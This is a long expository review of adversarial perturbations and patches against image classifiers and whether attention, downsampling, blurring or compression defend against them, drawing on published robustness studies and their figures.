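# Attention, downsampling and filtering as defences against adversarial images

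## Adversarial images, attention and image filters

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an image, chosen to make a computer vision model give a wrong answer. The changed image usually looks the same to a person. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) first reported the effect in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. By searching for the change that most increased a network's error, they found one that was hardly perceptible and also fooled another network trained on different images. Multimodal models, language models that also take images as input, contain an image encoder much like an ordinary image classifier. Jain, Arık and Thakur (2026), in their survey *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models*, report that perturbations made for classifiers can fool these encoders too.

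Two defences against adversarial perturbations recur in the literature. The first is to use a model built on attention, a mechanism that gives some parts of an input more weight than others. Such a model might resist perturbations because it ignores much of the image. The second is to shrink, blur or compress the image before the model receives it, which might remove the perturbation and leave the object recognisable. Testing either defence requires agreement on how much the attacker may change the image, how the attack works and what the attacker knows.

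### The perturbation budget

Researchers limit how much an attacker may change an image, because otherwise the attacker could change the model's answer by swapping a photograph of a dog for one of a cat. This limit is called the perturbation budget, written ε. A changed image x′ is adversarial if its distance from the original x is at most ε and the model classifies x correctly but puts x′ in another class. An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong class, while a targeted attack must produce a specific class the attacker chose in advance.

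*Feature Squeezing* (Xu, Evans and Qi, 2017), a study of image filters as a defence, sets out the three usual measures of distance. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value, so an attacker with an L∞ budget of ε may alter every pixel by up to ε. The L2 norm is the ordinary Euclidean distance, which can stay small when many pixels change slightly. The L0 norm counts how many pixels change, regardless of how much each one changes.

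Most work on whole-image perturbations uses L∞. Digital images usually store each colour value as a brightness level from 0 to 255, so a budget of ε = 8/255 lets each value move up or down by as many as eight levels. That budget is common on CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32-pixel colour photographs in ten classes. Four levels is common on ImageNet, which has larger photographs in a thousand classes, and Bhojanapalli, Chakrabarti and colleagues (2021) allowed just one in *Understanding Robustness of Transformers for Image Classification*. A budget can also be too large to be a meaningful test. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) point out in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* that an attacker who may change every pixel by more than half the brightness range can turn any picture into a uniform grey, which no classifier could label.

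In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) offered an explanation of why a change of one level in 256 can matter. They started from a model that multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the results. If an attacker moves every input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, every change increases the sum. With n inputs and an average weight magnitude of m, the sum grows by εmn. A 224-by-224 colour image has 150,528 input values, so if every weight had magnitude 0.01, changing each value by 0.007 on a scale from 0 to 1 would increase the sum by about 10.5. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out, typically shifting the sum by about 0.03. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks are close enough to linear for the same reasoning to apply. They changed the answer of GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier of the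 time, with ε = 0.007, about the smallest step that an 8-bit image can record.

### Projected gradient descent and AutoAttack

To find a good perturbation in a deep network, an attacker needs the network's gradient: for each pixel, the direction and rate at which a small change would raise the loss, the number that measures how wrong the answer is. Goodfellow and colleagues used the gradient once, moving every pixel by the whole budget in the direction of its gradient's sign. This is the fast gradient sign method. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each one:

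xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign( ∇ₓ L(θ, xᵗ, y) ) )

Here xᵗ is the image after t steps, y its correct label, θ the model's parameters, L the loss and α the step size. The projection Π moves any pixel outside the budget back to the nearest permitted value.

On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used a budget of eight levels and a step size of two. Suppose an attack with these settings starts from three pixel values of 120, 57 and 254, where the gradient is +0.3, −0.002 and +0.05. The step uses only the signs of the gradient, so it changes the values to 122, 55 and 256, and the last is then reduced to the maximum of 255. If the first pixel's gradient stays positive, its value reaches 128 after four steps. A fifth step would take it to 130, which is ten levels from the start and over the budget, so the projection returns it to 128.

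Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images, and the final losses came out very close together. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better, and built a defence on that basis. Adversarial training means training a model on attacked images so that it learns to classify them correctly, and they wrote it as a contest between two optimisations:

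min over θ of the average of [ max over permitted δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The inner part is the attack, which searches for the perturbation δ that does the most damage to the current model. The outer part is the training, which adjusts θ to reduce that damage. The defence depends heavily on the strength of the inner attack. Networks that Mądry and colleagues trained on single-step perturbations with a large budget showed no resistance to PGD, whereas a CIFAR-10 network trained on seven-step PGD had a robust accuracy of 45.8%, meaning that it classified that share of images correctly under a 20-step attack. Its accuracy on clean images was 87.3%, compared with 95.2% for the same kind of network after ordinary training.

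PGD has weaknesses, though, that for some years made many defences look more robust than they were. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, attributed them to the fixed step size and the usual loss function, cross-entropy. When a network gives the correct class a probability very close to 1, the gradient of the cross-entropy becomes so small that computer arithmetic rounds it to zero. PGD then has no direction to follow, and the attack fails although adversarial images still exist within the budget. This is a case of gradient masking, in which a defence hides useful gradients.

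Croce and Hein's remedy, AutoAttack, runs four attacks on each image and counts a success if any of them works. Two are versions of PGD that shorten their steps when progress stalls. One of these uses cross-entropy and the other a loss that does not depend on how confident the network is. The third attack looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the predicted class. The fourth, Square Attack, tries random changes and keeps those that help. Because it uses no gradients, it is useful against gradient masking. Croce and Hein tested 49 published models with AutoAttack, and for all but one they measured a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported. The drop exceeded ten percentage points for 13 models and thirty for eight.

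Testing with a single attack can greatly overstate a model's robustness. One CIFAR-10 model classified 93.5% of clean images correctly, and its designers had reported a robust accuracy of 31.4%. Its accuracy was 89.5% under the cross-entropy version of PGD but zero under the other version. By contrast, AutoAttack lowered the robust accuracy of a model by Mądry and colleagues only from 47.0% to 44.0%. Croce and Hein were right to recommend AutoAttack only as a minimum test, because an unusual defence may need an attack designed for it.

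### Adversarial patches

The attacks described so far spread a faint change over the whole image. An adversarial patch changes only a small region, but the attacker can set its pixels to any values, so the change is plainly visible. Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017) introduced the idea in *Adversarial Patch* with a printed sticker. Their classifier labelled a photograph of a banana on a table "banana" with 97% confidence. After they put the sticker on the table, it labelled the scene "toaster" with 99% confidence.

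Brown and colleagues optimised the patch over many images, pasting it into each at a random position, size and angle, and adjusting its pixels to raise the average log-probability of "toaster". A patch made this way does not depend on the scene, so an attacker can print it and leave it somewhere without knowing what else the camera will see. They suspected that the patch works because a classifier has to pick one label for an image with several items in it, and so learns to find the most salient one, and the patch is more salient to the network than any real object. If so, attention may not protect a model against patches, since a mechanism that concentrates on the most telling part of an image could concentrate on the patch.

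Later attackers did not need access to the model's internals. According to *PatchCleanser* (2021), *PatchAttack* used reinforcement learning, a method of trial and reward, to design patches without this access.

### From image patches to attention weights

For most of the 2010s the standard vision model was the convolutional network, which applies small local filters across the whole image. Each unit in an early layer depends on only a few neighbouring pixels, and the network combines information from opposite corners only after several layers. Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) proposed a different design, the vision transformer (ViT), in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*.

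A vision transformer first cuts the image into a grid of square patches, which are unrelated to adversarial patches. Cutting an image of H × W pixels into patches P pixels wide gives HW/P² patches, so a 224 × 224 image with 16-pixel patches gives 14 × 14 = 196. Each of these patches holds 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 colour values. The model multiplies these values by a learned matrix to get one vector per patch, called a token, and adds a vector that encodes the patch's position. It also includes one extra token that doesn't correspond to any patch. After the last layer, the classifier computes its answer from this extra token alone, so any image information it uses must have reached that token by then.

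Attention carries the information there. The mechanism comes from machine translation, where Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) built a whole model on it in *Attention Is All You Need*. From each token the model computes three vectors: a query, a key and a value. Stacked row by row, they form the matrices Q, K and V, and the layer's output is

softmax( QKᵀ / √d ) V

where d is the length of each query and key. In words: compare each token's query with every token's key by multiplying them entry by entry and adding up, which gives a score for each pair of tokens. Divide the scores by √d, because long vectors would otherwise produce very large scores and vanishing gradients during training. Softmax then turns each token's scores into positive weights that sum to one, by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing by the total. Each token's output is the average of all the values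 under those weights.

If a token has scaled scores of 2, 0 and −2 for three patches, their weights are 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016. Even the patch with the lowest score contributes 1.6% of its value. Because *e* raised to any power is positive, ordinary attention never completely discards a patch. With 197 tokens, one attention operation produces 197 × 197 = 38,809 positive weights. A transformer runs several of these operations, called heads, in parallel in every layer, and a patch with little weight in one head may have a lot in another.

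### Soft and hard attention

Soft attention gives every part of the input a nonzero weight, while hard attention processes only selected parts and discards the rest. *Show, Attend and Tell* (Xu, Ba and colleagues, 2015) compares the two in a model that writes captions for images. For each word of the caption, the model computes a weight αᵢ for each location i in the image. The soft version passes on the weighted average of all the locations' features. The hard version draws one location at random, with probability αᵢ, and passes on only that location's features.

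Soft attention is smooth, meaning that a slight change in the input changes the output only slightly, so standard gradient training works. Hard attention makes a choice that has no useful gradient, so Xu, Ba and colleagues had to estimate one by sampling. This also makes hard attention harder to test as a defence, because attackers lack a useful gradient too, and a gradient attack may fail because of gradient masking rather than robustness.

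Their formulas also show that the hard version selects a region only after computing features for every location, and uses all of them to make the choice. A perturbation outside the chosen region could therefore change which region is chosen. A model fully ignores the pixels outside its region only if it selects the region without using them.

The hypothesis about attention is that a model that ignores most of an image gives an attacker fewer pixels to exploit. A pixel that cannot affect the answer is of no use to an attacker, and it contributes nothing to Goodfellow and colleagues' sum. But the remaining pixels then determine the whole answer, and an attacker can also target the mechanism that selects them. Jain and colleagues describe such attacks on multimodal models, in which an altered input draws attention towards misleading features or away from useful ones.

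### What the common filters do to pixels

Filters change the model's input but not the model itself. In *Reveal of Vision Transformers Robustness against Adversarial Attacks*, Aldahdooh, Hamidouche and Déforges (2021) tested several filters and describe three that slide a small window over the image and replace the pixel at its centre. Averaging replaces it with the mean of the pixels in the window, Gaussian blur with a weighted mean that gives more weight to pixels near the centre, and median filtering with the window's median brightness.

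Mean, Gaussian and median filters treat an isolated change differently. Suppose the centre of a nine-pixel window has a brightness of 190 and the other eight pixels have 100. Averaging gives 110. A common Gaussian window, which weights the centre 4/16, the side neighbours 2/16 and the corners 1/16, gives 122.5. The median is 100, the same as if the centre had matched its neighbours. Median filtering is therefore suited to countering attacks that alter a few pixels a lot, and it keeps edges sharp where the other two soften them. When an attack shifts every pixel in the window by the same amount, all three filters leave the shift intact.

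JPEG compression works on blocks of 8 by 8 pixels. It rewrites each block as a sum of wave patterns, from coarse to fine, and then rounds the strength of each pattern. It rounds the finest patterns most heavily, and many of them disappear. *The Effects of JPEG and JPEG2000 Compression on Attacks using Adversarial Examples* (2018) attributes most of the benefit of both formats to this loss of fine detail. Like blurring, JPEG acts as a low-pass filter, which removes fine detail and keeps coarse structure.

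Bit-depth reduction acts on brightness, not on the spatial pattern. Going from eight bits to three merges the 256 levels into eight bands of 32. If an attacker raises a pixel from 100 to 108, it stays in the band from 96 to 127 and the filter removes the change. But a pixel raised from 120 to 128 crosses into the next band, and the filter enlarges the change from eight levels to 32. If brightness values are evenly spread, about a quarter of eight-level shifts cross a boundary.

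Downsampling reduces the number of pixels in an image. One method halves the width and height by replacing each 2-by-2 block of pixels with its mean. If an attacker raises two pixels in a block by eight levels and lowers the other two by eight, the changes cancel out. If the attacker raises all four by eight, the resulting pixel is also eight levels higher. Some cruder methods keep one pixel from each block and drop the other three, so any change to the kept pixel remains in full.

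The hypothesis is that filters remove the perturbation while keeping the object. This assumes that the two differ in a way the filter can exploit, typically that the perturbation lies in fine detail and the object in coarse shapes. Xu, Evans and Qi argued that a filter might also help by mapping many different images to the same one, which leaves the attacker fewer distinct inputs to choose from. Dziugaite, Ghahramani and Roy (2016) found in *A study of the effect of JPG compression on adversarial images* that compression often restored much of the accuracy lost to small single-step perturbations but was not enough against larger ones.

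### What the attacker knows

A white-box attacker can compute the model's gradients, as PGD requires. Someone without that access can prepare the perturbation on a different model and hope that it carries over, which is a transfer attack, or can send the target many images and learn from its answers, as Square Attack does. The gap between these situations can be very large. Mądry and colleagues attacked their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network with seven-step PGD and a budget of eight levels, varying only the model on which they computed the perturbations:

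| Where the attacker computes the perturbation | Accuracy of the target |
|---|---|
| No attack | 87.3% |
| An ordinarily trained copy of the network | 86.0% |
| A separately initialised, adversarially trained copy | 64.2% |
| The target itself (white-box) | 50.0% |

The network was the same throughout. A reader given only the 86.0% would conclude that the attack hardly works, and one given only the 50.0% that it defeats the model on nearly half of all images.

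Tests of a filter also differ in whether the attacker took it into account. In a non-adaptive attack, the attacker prepares the image without considering the defence, and the defender then filters it. In an adaptive attack, the attacker knows about the filter and optimises the image to get through it, for instance by computing gradients for the filter and the model together. Knowing about the filter is separate from having access to the model. An attacker may have every parameter of the classifier without knowing that a blur is applied first, so a paper can report a "white-box" result for a filter that no informed attacker has tried to defeat. Tests that use AutoAttack can also be non-adaptive. Aldahdooh and colleagues ran it on unprotected models and filtered the resulting images afterwards, then tested adaptive attacks separately. Xu, Evans and Qi stated that their main results concerned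 "static" attackers and that adaptive ones needed more study.

A robust accuracy figure is therefore weak evidence of security unless it comes with a statement of what the attacker knew. The same is true of an attack success rate, the share of attacked images on which the attacker gets the intended error. Studies still differ in the access they assume. Of the 65 studies of multimodal models that Jain and colleagues tabulated, 36 assumed no access to the model's internals, 16 assumed full access, four assumed partial access and nine mixed these conditions. Even a strong adaptive attack gives only an upper limit on robust accuracy, because a better attack may follow. A lower limit requires a proof that no attack within stated bounds can change the model's answer. This is called certified robustness, and *PatchCleanser* offers it against adversarial patches.

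## What mathematics predicts about ignoring, shrinking and blurring

### Ignoring pixels in a linear score

Goodfellow and colleagues' linear model shows what an attacker loses when a classifier ignores pixels. Suppose the model answers "dog" if its score w·x, the weighted sum of the pixel values, is above zero. An attacker with a per-pixel budget ε can lower this score by at most

ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|) = ε‖w‖₁

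where ‖w‖₁, the L1 norm of the weights, is the sum of their sizes regardless of sign. A picture of a dog is safe if its score is larger than ε‖w‖₁.

Ignoring pixels removes their weights from this sum, but also removes their contribution to the score. Suppose a picture of a dog scores 6 and the attacker can move the score by 10, so the attack succeeds. If we keep a quarter of the pixels, with a quarter of the total weight, the attacker can move the score by only 2.5. The attack still succeeds if those pixels supplied a quarter of the original score, which leaves 1.5, but fails if they supplied half, which leaves 3. Ignoring pixels helps only when the remaining ones supply a larger share of the score than of the total weight.

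A similar rule holds for deep networks when the perturbation is small. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2019) show in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* that an attack changing each pixel by at most ε can raise the loss by about ε times the L1 norm of the loss's gradient, which takes the place of w. They trained convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 by several methods and found that a network's vulnerability closely followed the average size of its gradients, regardless of the training method. Unlike w, the gradient changes with the image, so a pixel that has no influence on the answer for the original image may gain some once the attacker has altered other pixels.

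### Why soft attention is not a fixed mask

Suppose a layer gave each of 196 patches a fixed weight of 1/196. Changing one patch could then change the layer's output by at most 1/196 of the change in that patch's value. Soft attention computes its weights from the image, so an attacker who alters a patch changes the output through both the patch's value and the weights. Because the weights sum to one, any weight that the altered patch gains comes from the unaltered patches.

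The softmax formula gives the size of the change required. Let all 196 patches start with equal scores, and let the attacker raise the score of one patch by s while the other 195 scores stay fixed. The weight of that patch becomes

eˢ / (eˢ + 195)

For this to equal 0.9, eˢ must be 195 × 9 = 1,755, so s = ln 1,755, or about 7.5. The weight grows slowly at first. It rises from 0.5% at s = 0 to 1.4% at s = 1, 9% at s = 3 and one half at s = 5.3. These scores have already been divided by √d, so if queries and keys have 64 entries each, the raw product of query and key has to rise by about 8 × 7.5 = 60. That is probably too much for a faint perturbation to achieve in a single layer. A large increase is easier to achieve with an adversarial patch, because the attacker can change its pixels freely, and experimenters have measured how much attention such patches attract.

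Attention is easier to shift when the top scores are nearly tied. If two patches share all the attention equally, raising one score by ln 9, about 2.2, gives that patch 90%. Yudin, Kudriashov and colleagues (2025) derive a general version of this contrast in *Pay Attention to Attention Distribution*. If p₁ is the largest attention weight and p₂ the second largest, the sensitivity of the weights to small changes in the scores is at most p₁(1 − p₁ + p₂). This bound peaks at one half when two patches share all the attention equally. It approaches zero when one patch has nearly all the attention or when many patches share it evenly. In ViT-L, a large vision transformer, the bound differed from the true sensitivity by 3.5% on average.

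This result gives some support to the hypothesis about attention, since attention firmly concentrated on one patch does not shift easily under a small perturbation. Yudin and colleagues also trained models with a penalty on this sensitivity, and the models' robustness measures improved on CIFAR and on Imagenette, a small subset of ImageNet. But there is a risk of gradient masking, because gradients through the attention weights vanish at both extremes. Yudin and colleagues describe this as an obstacle to training, and it is an obstacle to PGD for the same reason. A gradient attack may fail to move the weights even though a larger, coordinated change within the budget would move them.

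A patch with a low weight in one head can influence the answer through later layers as well as through the other heads. A transformer's residual connections add each layer's input to its output, so a patch's token keeps its content for later layers to use, even if no other token draws on it in the current layer. The base-sized model of Dosovitskiy and colleagues has 12 layers of 12 heads, so a patch would have little influence on the answer only if it had a low weight in all 144 heads and in every indirect route through other patches.

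### Attention has no global Lipschitz bound

Proving that a model's output cannot change quickly limits what an attacker can do. A function is Lipschitz continuous if there is a number K such that changing the input by any amount changes the output by at most K times that amount. The smallest such K is its Lipschitz constant. Suppose every class score of a classifier has a constant of at most K, and the top class leads the next by m. The lead can shrink by at most 2K times the size of the perturbation, so no perturbation smaller than m/(2K) can change the answer.

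For fully connected and convolutional networks, multiplying together a bound for each layer gives a valid K, though often a very loose one. *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih, 2020) proved that no such K exists for standard attention, which compares queries and keys by multiplying them. This holds even when each token is a single number. If three tokens have values 0, c and −c, and the score of any pair is their product, then the first token's scores are all zero, so it attends to the three tokens equally and its output is their mean, 0. If its value rises slightly above 0, its score with c goes up and its score with −c goes down, which moves the output towards c. The output changes (2c² + 1)/3 times as fast as the input, which is 1 when c is 1, 67 when c is 10 and 6,667 when c is 100. Since c can be arbitrarily large, no single K covers every case.

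Pixel values in an image have a limited range. Kim and colleagues point out that attention has a Lipschitz constant if its inputs stay within a fixed range, but that the constant depends on the range. *How Smooth Is Attention?* (2023) shows that when every token lies within a fixed distance of zero, the constant grows at most in proportion to √n, where n is the number of tokens. Some inputs reach this rate unless n is very large. Doubling the width and height of an image while keeping the patch size fixed quadruples the number of patches and so doubles this worst-case bound. Attention is much more stable for other inputs. For example, if all the tokens are identical, the local rate of change stays small no matter how many there are.

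*Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), a review of the field, still describes attention as having local bounds but no global one. This makes robustness harder to prove for transformers, but it doesn't mean they are easier to attack than convolutional networks, which small perturbations fool even though their Lipschitz constant is finite. Kim and colleagues also designed a version of attention with a global bound. It scores a pair of tokens by the distance between query and key, and computes both with the same learned matrix.

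### What averaging removes and what it leaves

Averaging over larger blocks removes more of a random perturbation but none of a uniform one. Suppose a defender replaces each 4-by-4 block of pixels with its mean, and the attacker has a budget of 8/255, or eight levels per pixel. If the attacker randomly raises or lowers each pixel by all eight levels, the change in the mean has a standard deviation of 8/√16 = 2 levels. All 16 pixels move in the same direction in only about one block in 33,000. As with 2-by-2 blocks, a checkerboard of raised and lowered pixels cancels out, while raising every pixel by eight levels raises the mean by eight.

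An attacker who doesn't know about the filter usually achieves only part of the possible change in a block's mean. Suppose the attacker follows the gradient of the unfiltered model, raising 12 pixels in a 16-pixel block and lowering the other four, each by eight levels. The mean then rises by four levels, half of what an informed attacker would achieve by raising all 16.

With a linear score, averaging removes none of an informed attacker's perturbation. If a classifier of the shrunken image gives the mean of block k a weight uₖ, each of the block's 16 original pixels has an effective weight of uₖ/16, and the absolute values of these weights add up to |uₖ|. The attacker shifts every pixel in a block by ε in whichever direction hurts the classifier. Over all blocks, this moves the score by ε‖u‖₁, as much as attacking the small image directly with the same per-pixel budget.

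Averaging can still help by changing what the model responds to. Suppose the defender enlarges the averaged image to its original size and passes it to the original linear classifier. In one block, ten pixels have a weight of +1 and six have a weight of −1. Without averaging, the attacker can change this block's contribution by up to 16ε. With averaging, every pixel in the block has the same value, so the weights sum to 4 and the attacker can change the contribution by only up to 4ε. But averaging also removes any evidence in the differences between those pixels. As with ignored pixels, the defender gains only if averaging removes more of the model's sensitivity than of its evidence.

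Blurring also averages neighbouring pixels, but without dividing the image into fixed blocks. A sliding average over four neighbouring pixels in one direction completely removes a wave that repeats every four pixels in that direction, but leaves 97.6% of the height of a wave that repeats every 32 pixels. An attacker who knows about the blur will therefore choose broad, smooth patterns, and such low-frequency attacks exist in practice. If resizing skips pixels instead of averaging them, the attacker needs to change only the pixels that remain.

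Averaging does help against an informed attacker with a fixed L2 budget. Shifting 16 pixels by the same amount changes the image four times as much in Euclidean distance as shifting one, so the attacker can shift the average of 16 pixels only a quarter as far as a single pixel. This advantage depends partly on how the budget is set, because a larger image can contain more total change before a viewer notices. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues argue that an L2 budget should grow with the square root of the number of input values, which keeps the typical change per pixel constant. Under that convention, the advantage disappears.

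### Whether higher resolution makes attacks easier

If shrinking an image only leaves the attacker with the same per-pixel budget on fewer pixels, this helps only if smaller images are inherently safer. Goodfellow and colleagues' sum suggested that they are, since it grows in proportion to the number of inputs when the average weight stays the same. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues pointed out that the average weight shrinks as the number of inputs grows. Before training, designers usually draw a neuron's weights at random with a variance inversely proportional to its number of inputs, d, so that signals keep roughly the same strength from layer to layer. A typical weight then has a size of about 1/√d, and the sizes of d such weights add up to about √d. A 224-pixel colour image has 49 times as many values as a 32-pixel one, so this argument predicts that it is 7 times as vulnerable.

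Simon-Gabriel and colleagues proved the same growth for deep networks of fully connected or convolutional layers with ReLU units, which replace negative values with zero. The proof applies to networks before training. It assumes independent random weights with an average of zero, and units that switch off half the time regardless of those weights. It does not cover residual connections or attention.

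To test whether the pattern holds after training, they enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 to 64, 128 and 256 pixels a side by copying pixels, and trained separate networks of similar design at each size. Under PGD with a very small budget, about a fifth of a brightness level, vulnerability still grew in proportion to √d, while accuracy on clean images stayed the same. Adversarial training slowed this growth and, when strong enough, nearly eliminated it, but by then accuracy had begun to fall.

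Copying pixels adds no information, so it shouldn't make a sensible classifier worse. In *Are Adversarial Examples Inevitable?*, Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018) proved a version of this for MNIST, a set of 28-by-28-pixel images of handwritten digits, with each pixel replaced by a b-by-b block of identical pixels. Suppose that, for every classifier of the original images, a random digit of some class has an adversarial perturbation of L2 size ε with probability at least p. Then the same is true of the enlarged images with perturbations of size bε, and the converse also holds. A perturbation of size bε on the enlarged image allows the same change per pixel as one of size ε on the original.

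Enlarging the images cannot make the task harder, because a classifier for the large images can average each block and apply the best small-image classifier to the result. Averaging reduces any perturbation of size bε to one of at most ε, so the large-image classifier is at least as robust as the small-image one.

Shafahi and colleagues' experiments distinguish the best possible classifier from the one that training finds. After ordinary training, networks for the enlarged digits were far easier to fool. After adversarial training, a network for 56-pixel digits withstood L2 perturbations about twice as large as a network for 28-pixel digits did, and the size roughly doubled again for 112-pixel digits, as the theorem predicts. They also compared 56-pixel digits, which have 3,136 input values, with CIFAR-10 images, which have 3,072. CIFAR-10 models were much more vulnerable with or without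 adversarial training, which suggests that the complexity of the images matters more than the number of input values.

The theorem is therefore compatible with √d growth. It concerns the limits on all classifiers. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues' result is more useful to a defender who trains models in the standard way, because it concerns the networks that such training produces.

More recently, *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability* (Haldar, Xing and Song, 2024) supports it. The paper compares the number of input values with the intrinsic dimension, roughly the number of independent ways in which the images in a set vary. It analyses networks with two layers of weights, trained on clean data until convergence. The data form clusters whose centres point in nearly perpendicular directions, and the clusters also differ by small random offsets unrelated to the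 underlying signal. The network learns to use these offsets because they help to separate the clusters, so an attacker can fool it by changing them. As the gap between the two numbers grows, the per-pixel change needed to fool the network tends to zero. If the offsets are as large as the assumptions allow, the change needed shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the gap, apart from a logarithmic factor.

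In one experiment, Haldar and colleagues added plain grey borders to MNIST images. A three-pixel border increases the number of pixels from 784 to 1,156 but adds no evidence about which digit is shown. A network that ignored the border would have been exactly as robust as before, but the change needed to fool the trained networks shrank as the border widened. The networks had not learned from ordinary training to ignore pixels that never varied.

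Haldar and colleagues also trained ResNet-18, a convolutional network, to tell dogs from churches in images 64, 128 and 320 pixels a side. The estimated intrinsic dimension rose only from about 29 to 31, while the number of input values rose from 12,288 to 307,200. The networks, which all had ordinary training, became easier to fool at each increase in resolution. Haldar and colleagues suggest that adversarial training would close the gap between intrinsic dimension and number of input values, because perturbed training images vary in every direction, but their theorem does not cover adversarial training.

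In the broadest test, from June 2026, Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (*The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*) shrank large photographs to four sizes, so that the smaller versions really did lose detail. They used three image sets: 15 kinds of vegetable seed, 30 kinds of food, and the output of ten AI image generators, where the task is to name the generator. They trained 192 models, each at a single size, covering four architectures and four kinds of training or defence. For each model they measured the smallest distortion at which PGD fooled it on 90% of the images it had classified correctly. The table shows this distortion for the most robust model at each size, converted from mean squared error to a typical change per pixel value in brightness levels.

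| Image set | 64 px | 128 px | 256 px | 400 px |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vegetable seeds | 6.6 | 2.6 | 2.2 | 1.7 |
| Food | 4.5 | 3.1 | 2.4 | 1.9 |
| AI image generators | 2.2 | 1.6 | 0.65 | 0.45 |

As the side length rose from 64 to 400 pixels, the distortion fell by a factor of 2.4 to 4.8. If it had fallen in proportion to 1/√d, the factor would have been 6.25, the ratio of the side lengths. The decline may have been slower because 11 of the 12 models in the table had adversarial training, which Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found weakens the effect of size. Undefended models varied widely. For ResNet-50, a larger relative of ResNet-18, the distortion fell by a factor of about 2.8 on food and 11 on the image generators. The effect may be strongest on the generators because that task depends on faint traces in the image.

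Low resolution also has a drawback, since the smaller models typically had lower accuracy on clean images. The distortion measure doesn't reflect this because it leaves out images that a model already got wrong. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues note that under very weak attacks a high-resolution model may still classify more images correctly overall.

The cause is also unsettled. One of the four architectures used a frozen image encoder from CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, and resized every image to 224 pixels before encoding it. On food images, the distortion needed to fool the undefended version still fell from 0.51 to 0.20 levels as the original images grew. The encoder's input size cannot explain that fall, because it was always 224 pixels.

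Nor does the best-known geometric argument explain it. Shafahi and colleagues proved that adversarial perturbations are unavoidable for classes that are spread widely enough over the space of possible images. In the form that Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues give, correcting a misprint, a random image of a class is misclassified or has an adversarial perturbation of L2 size ε with probability at least

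1 − U · e^(−πε²) / (2πε)

Here U is the highest density of the class, equal to 1 if its images fill the space evenly. With U = 1 and ε = 1, the result is 99.3%, even though ε = 1 allows a change no larger than turning one pixel value from black to white. Real images are far from evenly spread. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues used the volume each class occupies to estimate how concentrated it is. For an average class of seeds at 32 pixels, their figure implies a U of at least about e²⁴⁵⁰. The formula then gives a negative probability, which is uninformative. The concentration increased with resolution. They leave open whether the cause lies in geometry, in the images or in the networks.

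Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, attribute the problem to the networks. They took the region of inputs that a network assigns to a class with over 90% confidence and estimated its dimension, the number of directions in which it extends. For an undefended CIFAR-10 network, the dimension was about 3,060 out of 3,072, compared with about 20 for natural images of a class. If the "cat" region extends in nearly every direction, most images of other things lie close to it. Across 18 networks, those with lower-dimensional regions had higher robust accuracy.

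The same held for a CLIP encoder built as a vision transformer, with a similarity threshold in place of the confidence level. Its regions extended in more than 135,000 of 150,528 directions, even for a meaningless string of letters. This counts against the idea that attention alone makes a model insensitive to most of its input. The estimates may be somewhat too high, because Salvatore and colleagues found their examples by starting from random noise, which already varies in every direction.

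### Training at low resolution and shrinking images for a fixed model

The experiments on resolution used a new model trained for each image size, whereas a defender who shrinks images before passing them to an existing model uses weights fitted to larger images.

Even when retraining is possible, low resolution is not clearly the best choice. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues built a 12-class set of about 80,000 ImageNet photographs at 256 pixels and compared adversarial training on the originals with adversarial training on shrunken copies. Training on the originals gave a much better trade-off between accuracy and vulnerability. But on enlarged CIFAR-10 images, adversarial training worked about equally well at every size. This is probably because shrinking a real high-resolution photograph discards useful detail, while enlarging a CIFAR-10 image only copies pixels and adds none.

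Averaging can also happen inside the network. Convolutional networks often shrink their internal grids by skipping positions, and Simon-Gabriel and colleagues replaced this step with averages over 2-by-2 groups. An average gives each of its four inputs a weight of 1/4, while typical random weights for four inputs would be about 1/2, so the gradients should shrink. On CIFAR-10, networks with averaging were more robust at nearly the same accuracy. The gain was smaller than the theory predicted because training made their gradients about ten times larger.

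*Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* (2023) provides the most direct evidence for a fixed model. It adversarially trained eight models on 224-pixel images with a budget of 4/255, then attacked them at sizes between 192 and 384 pixels without retraining. All eight, including three vision transformers, were most robust at 256 or 288 pixels, above the training size. The table gives the accuracy of the best one, a convolutional network, under AutoAttack.

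| Budget | 192 px | 224 px (training size) | 256 px | 288 px | 320 px |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 74.1% | 75.9% | 76.9% | 77.7% | 77.2% |
| 4/255 | 53.0% | 56.1% | 57.3% | 57.2% | 56.6% |
| 8/255 | 29.5% | 30.4% | 31.0% | 29.8% | 27.9% |

Shrinking the input from 224 to 192 pixels removed about a quarter of the values that the attacker could change, yet robust accuracy at 4/255 fell by 3.2 percentage points. Losing image information hurt the model more than the smaller input hindered the attacker. At 8/255, however, the model did worse at 320 pixels than at any smaller size. The attackers perturbed the resized image directly. If a defender shrinks the image by averaging, an attacker who knows this and perturbs the original can change the smaller image by about as much, so these figures should be a fair guide to that case too. They apply to adversarially trained models, which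 are already less sensitive to fine detail than ordinary models and so have less of that sensitivity for a filter to remove.

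## Vision transformers and convolutional networks under the same attacks

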